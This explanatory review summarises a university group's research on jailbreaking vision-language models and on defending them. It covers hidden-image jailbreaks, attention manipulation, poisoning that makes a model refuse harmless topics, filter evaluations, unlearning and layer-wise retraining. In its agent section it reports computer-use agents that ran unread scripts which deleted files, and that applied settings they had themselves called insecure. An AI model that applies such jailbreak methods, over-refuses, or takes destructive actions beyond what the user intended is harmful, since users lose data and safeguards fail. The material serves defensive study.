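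In the university's first announcement, *UCR outs security flaw in AI query models*, Danelski (2024) claimed more than the paper showed. He wrote that the images could get past the safeguards of models "like ChatGPT", but the jailbreak results all come from LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. The researchers also tested Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, and both chatbots followed instructions written visibly in an image. This is a real weakness, but it is different from the jailbreak, which hides harmful content in an innocent-looking picture.

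In the same announcement, Dong gave the reason for publishing: "We are acting as attackers to ring the bell". The survey similarly argues that research on attacks leads to better defences. This is the usual view in computer security, and Abu-Ghazaleh's hardware papers rest on it too. Chip makers can often patch a reported flaw, but *Jailbreak in Pieces* offered no patch and only recommended that developers align the whole model rather than just its handling of text. The group later took up this problem in studies of unlearning and of the vision encoder's layers.

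### Whether image attacks transfer

An attack on a small open model matters more if it also works on models that the attacker cannot inspect. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of this in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacking more than 40 open models. Their images always worked on the models they were made for but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder. Making one image to attack eight models at once didn't help either.

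An image made for one model partly worked on another only if the two were near-copies. When two models differed only in some extra training data, the image raised the score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Attacking eight near-copies of the target together brought the score close to its maximum, but most attackers don't have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

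This is compatible with *Jailbreak in Pieces*, which used the same images on both of its models, because the two papers tested different kinds of image. Schaeffer and colleagues paired their images with openly harmful written requests and used the images to stop the model from refusing. They made each image by working backwards through the whole model, so it depended on that model's peculiarities. In the Riverside attack, the image itself carried the harmful content, and the researchers made it using only the encoder. Any model that uses the same encoder unchanged therefore receives the same numbers for that image. The model's response then depends on how well it understands images, as the results for LLaMA-Adapter V2 showed.

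So the negative result doesn't refute the Riverside claim, but it does suggest caution about extending that claim to a commercial model whose encoder is secret or modified. The attack would then have to transfer from one encoder to another, which *Jailbreak in Pieces* did not test. Schaeffer and colleagues said they did not claim that transfer was impossible, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported images that transfer considerably better.

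### Complete systems with content filters

The 2023 experiments tested models without the filters that companies often add to check the user's input before the model receives it and the model's answer before the user does. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference these filters make. ACL published their paper, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026), in July 2026. They ran ten published text jailbreaks against seven models, including GPT-4o, and checked the inputs and outputs with six filters. Their test set had 417 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic.

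They concluded that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request in the set, and a filter that flags everything will catch any attack. The results for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter, are better evidence that filters can detect attacks. It usually missed fewer than 5% of attempts and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless requests. Those requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones (a history of bomb technology, for instance), so the rate of false alarms would probably be lower in ordinary use. Llama Guard, a smaller model built for filtering, wrongly flagged only 6% and ran about 250 times faster than o3, but it missed 48% of attempts in the worst case.

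The results also bear on the survey's doubts about filters. One of the ten attacks disguises a harmful request as a programming task, and it succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo without filters. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 47% of these attempts, Llama Guard missed 21%, and o3 missed 1%. A capable filter can evidently detect some disguised requests. However, the attackers who designed these jailbreaks were mostly not trying to evade a filter, and the survey's doubts were about attackers who are.

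The success rates of 87% and 63%, measured on two 2023 models without added filters, therefore no longer show how often such an attack would work on a product, if they ever did. It is harder to say how much filters would reduce these rates, since Xin and colleagues tested no images. Many of their best results come from checking the input, and a filter that checks only text would not flag a harmless written request. Part of the argument for image attacks was that people and filters can easily spot harmful text.

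An output filter doesn't have this problem, because it checks the answer regardless of how the request arrived. Without filters, one text attack succeeded 98% of the time on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Given only the outputs, o3 flagged 95% and Llama Guard 69%. If image attacks produce similar answers, a good output filter would stop most of them.

Abu-Ghazaleh's group has continued to look for new attacks. In *Attention Eclipse*, which Dong lists as a paper at the EMNLP conference in 2025, Zaree, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues got past safety alignment by manipulating attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the rest. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) showed that someone who tampers with the training data can exploit a model's alignment to make it refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group. This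 biases the model without producing any harmful text for a filter to catch.

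## Why safety training fails, and attempts to repair it

After *Jailbreak in Pieces*, the group looked for a way to make vision-language models refuse harmful requests that arrive through an image. Collecting harmful images for more safety training, the obvious remedy, is expensive, and every new kind of input, such as audio or video, would need its own dataset.

### Unlearning with text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tried something cheaper. In the models they studied, every input ends up in the language model, whatever form it arrived in. So they asked whether training the language model on text alone would also protect it against images. The preprint appeared in mid-2024, and an EMNLP conference volume published the paper that November as *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*

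Unlearning is further training meant to remove a behaviour or knowledge from a model. In the preprint, the training minimizes a sum of three terms:

−0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + L_normal

L_harm is small when the model is likely to give a known harmful answer, so subtracting it from the total loss makes that answer less likely. L_refuse is small when the model is likely to refuse a harmful request. L_normal is small when the trained model's answers to ordinary questions stay close to the original model's. Training leaves the vision encoder unchanged.

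The researchers compared this with unlearning on images and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired answers but doesn't push it away from harmful ones. For the image training they used FigStep, a small set of pictures containing typed harmful requests, and JailbreakV, a more varied collection. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 against the images from *Jailbreak in Pieces*:

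| Training | Attack success (Llama Guard) | Attack success (human raters) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 92.0% | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 7.7% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 28.5% | 16.2% | 14.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep | 61.1% | 32.7% | 13.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, JailbreakV | 7.9% | 19.2% | 14.3 hours |

On the other model they tested, LLaVA-1.6, text-only unlearning cut Llama Guard's figure from 54.9% to 2.1%.

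Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that unlearning with images has no benefit over unlearning with text alone, which takes about a sixth of the training time. The time saving is clear, but the comparison is not entirely fair to images, because the researchers tried image unlearning only with the narrow FigStep set. Fine-tuning on JailbreakV did about as well as text-only unlearning according to Llama Guard. It did worse according to the human raters, who judged only 252 outputs, or about 17 per figure if evenly divided. The researchers thought that the range of harms in the training data mattered much more than whether it included images.

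The models lost little usefulness in testing. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about ordinary pictures went from 68.2% to 68.5%. A model that predicts human preferences scored its answers to general questions lower than before (0.31, down from 0.49), while LLaVA-1.6's score barely changed. Neither test measures whether a model has started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised a more general problem with tests of this kind. In many of them, a model can tell from the written request alone what is risky about the image, so it can refuse without looking at the image. That would make text-only training seem more effective than it is. This is a serious objection to the JailbreakV results, since the requests there are often openly harmful, but a weaker objection to the results in the table, because the written requests in *Jailbreak in Pieces* are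 innocuous. In one of the published examples, the retrained model identified the objects in a picture as crack pipes and then declined to help, so it was evidently using the image.

The researchers hypothesized why unlearning carried over to images when ordinary safety training on text had not. They suggested that fine-tuning forces a model towards a set refusal so abruptly that it memorizes the training requests and their answers, and so fails to refuse unfamiliar requests. Once the model starts a harmful answer, it continues, because harmful text is the most likely continuation of harmful text. Unlearning also pushes the model away from harmful text, which they thought reduces memorization and helps the model stop even after it has started a harmful answer. They gave an example of a model that started to comply and then stopped, but did not measure how often this happened.

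### Layers of the vision encoder

The next study began with stopping a vision encoder early, which an engineer might do to save computing power. A vision encoder processes an image in a series of layers. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24, and its language model learned to use the output of the second-to-last. All the layers' outputs have the same dimensions, so the language model can accept the output of an earlier layer, such as layer 12, instead.

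In *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024), Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues tested how stopping the image encoder at an earlier layer affects safety in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. They paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures, the reverse of the pairing in *Jailbreak in Pieces*. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT refused to explain how to make a gun when it used the encoder's normal layer, but complied when the encoder stopped at layer 10 or 11.

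According to the paper's appendix, the safety training used only the encoder's normal layer. Another layer's output, combined with a harmful request, therefore puts the language model in a state that this training did not cover. The model can still interpret the request well enough to answer it, but no longer reliably refuses. This is a better explanation than the one in the abstract, which describes the problem as "an uneven distribution of harmful information" across the encoder's layers. That can't be quite right, since the pictures were harmless and the encoder never processes the text.

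The remedy is to repeat the safety training with the earlier layer's output. The team used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a second model trained on people's preferences scores the first model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They tried this only on LLaVA-1.5. Averaged over the layers, the attack success rate, as measured by Llama Guard, fell from 51% to 10.5% on new requests from the collection used in training. It fell less on two other sets, from 63% to 42% and from 65% to 38%.

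Llama Guard and human raters disagreed about which layers were the most dangerous. On the third of these sets, Llama Guard put the attack success rate at 75% for the first eight layers and 48.5% for the last eight, while human raters put it at 30% and 66%. Very early exits sometimes produce incoherent answers, and Llama Guard flagged some answers that agreed to a harmful request without giving any instructions. Retraining lowered the attack success rate by both measures, with the human average falling from 50% to 17%. These averages group the normal layer with seven other late ones, so on their own they can't show how much of the original harm came from stopping early.

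Retraining barely changed accuracy, but stopping early reduced it. The model correctly answered 74% of questions about pictures with the late layers, 47% with the middle ones and 25% with the early ones. Few developers would want a model that gets three-quarters of such questions wrong, so the late layers probably matter most in practice. Retraining worked best on those layers, where attacks succeeded between 4% and 22% of the time afterwards.

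Bernstein (2025), in *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, presented the work for the university as a way to keep models safe when developers strip them down for phones and cars. According to the article, the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous queries, but that is too generous a description of averages of 10% to 42%. The study also shortened only the vision encoder, not the much larger language model, and the method works on one layer at a time. Bachu and colleagues left training for all layers at once to future work because they thought it might weaken the protection of individual layers and make the model less useful.

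### The structure of the input

The software around a chat model adds markers to the user's words to show where the user's turn ends, where the assistant's begins and where an image belongs. Safety training normally uses one fixed arrangement of these markers and teaches the model to refuse only when it writes the assistant's part. In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the arrangement changes but the request stays the same.

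They varied whose turn the model had to write and where the image came in the input, which made eight arrangements including the standard text-only form. They tried 520 harmful requests from AdvBench on three small open models and averaged the verdicts of two automated judges. In the standard form, the requests succeeded 0.7% of the time on Qwen2-VL, 24% on LLaVA-1.5 and 6% on Phi-3.5-vision. The average rates over the other seven arrangements were 21%, 75% and 47%.

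One of those seven is ordinary use, with an image in its usual place. This alone raised LLaVA-1.5's rate to 57%, so unusual structure doesn't account for the whole increase. The content of the image hardly mattered, since a picture of flowers had nearly the same effect as one of firearms.

The researchers also looked at the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Let r be the average activation for 500 harmful requests minus the average for 500 harmless ones. Moving a harmful request's activation in the direction −r makes the request look more harmless to the model. If a new arrangement shifts the activation by a, then the coefficient

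a · (−r) / ‖r‖²

measures how far the shift goes in that direction. A value of 1 covers the whole distance between the two averages. In Qwen2-VL, changing both the role and the image position brought the coefficient close to 1 in the middle layers. This was more than either change did alone, and the combined change also succeeded more often.

This suggests that the model failed to recognize the requests as harmful, rather than recognizing them and answering anyway. But the researchers calculated a only from successful attempts, so the result doesn't show that failed attempts shifted the activations any less.

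As a remedy, they trained each model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones in all eight arrangements, using about 8,000 requests, roughly half of them harmful. The averages of 21%, 75% and 47% fell to 0%, 2.6% and 2.3%. The test requests were new but the arrangements were the ones used in training, so it is unclear how well the remedy would work on a ninth. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 68% to 63%, a loss the researchers called minimal. Qwen2-VL's accuracy hardly changed, and Phi-3.5-vision's rose from 63% to 72%.

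Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't rearrange its input, because the company's software adds the markers, but anyone who runs an open model can. The weakness could also cause harm without an attacker. Shayegani and colleagues first noticed it when they had a model write both sides of artificial conversations, and the simulated user became manipulative and deceptive. Developers use conversations like these as training data, so harmful behaviour in the user's part could carry over into later models.

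### Agents that pursue a goal blindly

A computer-use agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. Erfan Shayegani studied such agents during an internship at Microsoft, with Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh among his co-authors. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) defined "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context.

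Unlike a jailbreak, this needs no attacker. The user can be honest and the request ordinary, and nobody wants the damage.

In one task, the user says that a script in the current folder organizes files and asks the agent to run it. The folder contains two scripts. A careful agent would read both, or ask the user which one to run. Agents often guessed from the file names and ran a script without reading it, which deleted all the files.

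The benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks in a simulated Ubuntu desktop, 30 of each of three kinds:

- Tasks that look harmless until the agent sees the context. For example, the user asks the agent to share meeting notes that also contain private remarks.
- Ambiguous tasks, such as the one with the two scripts.
- Contradictory or impossible tasks, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk.

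The judge was another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. For each run, it received the agent's reasoning and actions, a text description of the screen at each step, and a note on what to look for in that task. It decided whether the agent had shown blind goal-directedness and whether it had fully carried out the undesired action.

| Model | Blind goal-directedness | Undesired action completed |
|---|---|---|
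| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The two smallest models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B, did the least damage, but only because they were bad at finishing what they had started.

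The 80.8% average does not estimate how often agents behave like this in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The first column also mixes serious failures with trivial ones, such as opening an image editor before noticing that the requested picture size is negative. Comparisons between models are more informative, although with 90 tasks the margin of error is about ±10 points, so the two Claude models are effectively tied. All nine models are more than a year old, and these rates may not hold for newer agents.

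The judge seems fairly accurate. The researchers compared its verdicts on 48 of GPT-4.1's runs with the majority verdict of three members of their team. It flagged every run in which the majority had found blind goal-directedness, and about 9% of the runs it flagged were false alarms. If it were equally accurate for all nine models, the average rate of blind goal-directedness would be about 73%.

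Prompting helped, sometimes a lot. One added instruction was to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and so on. Another also told the agent to pause and reflect before each step, which lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. Most other models improved less, and Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse. These scores don't measure any loss of usefulness, so an agent that refused every task would get a perfect 0%.

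Some agents noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. With the first instruction, o4-mini wrote that a requested permission setting was insecure and named a safer one, then applied the insecure setting. Claude Sonnet 4 called the 20,000-gigabyte partition unsafe and unrealistic but continued because the user had asked for it. Shayegani and colleagues described these as illustrative cases and did not measure how common they were.

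### Public statements and joint recommendations

The university's articles on this research name Abu-Ghazaleh but quote his colleagues. Danelski quoted only Dong on the image jailbreak, and Bernstein quoted Saketh Bachu and the study's senior author, Amit Roy-Chowdhury. Neither article gives Abu-Ghazaleh's views on AI policy or long-term AI risks, and no such statement by him has turned up elsewhere, though his talks and interviews may contain some.

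Abu-Ghazaleh shares his published positions on AI safety with his co-authors, and they differ between papers. *Jailbreak in Pieces* called for aligning the whole model. The unlearning study then found that training on text could protect against images too, and advised developers to build a varied text collection before paying for images. The two later studies of vision-language models again recommended broader alignment, covering every encoder layer and every role in a conversation. Shayegani and colleagues listed the group's own unlearning method among those that assume a standard input structure and so remain vulnerable when it changes.

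For agents, Shayegani and colleagues recommended both training against blind goal-directedness and monitoring for it while the agent works. Filtering the user's request would miss much of it, because the request is often harmless and the problem arises several steps later.
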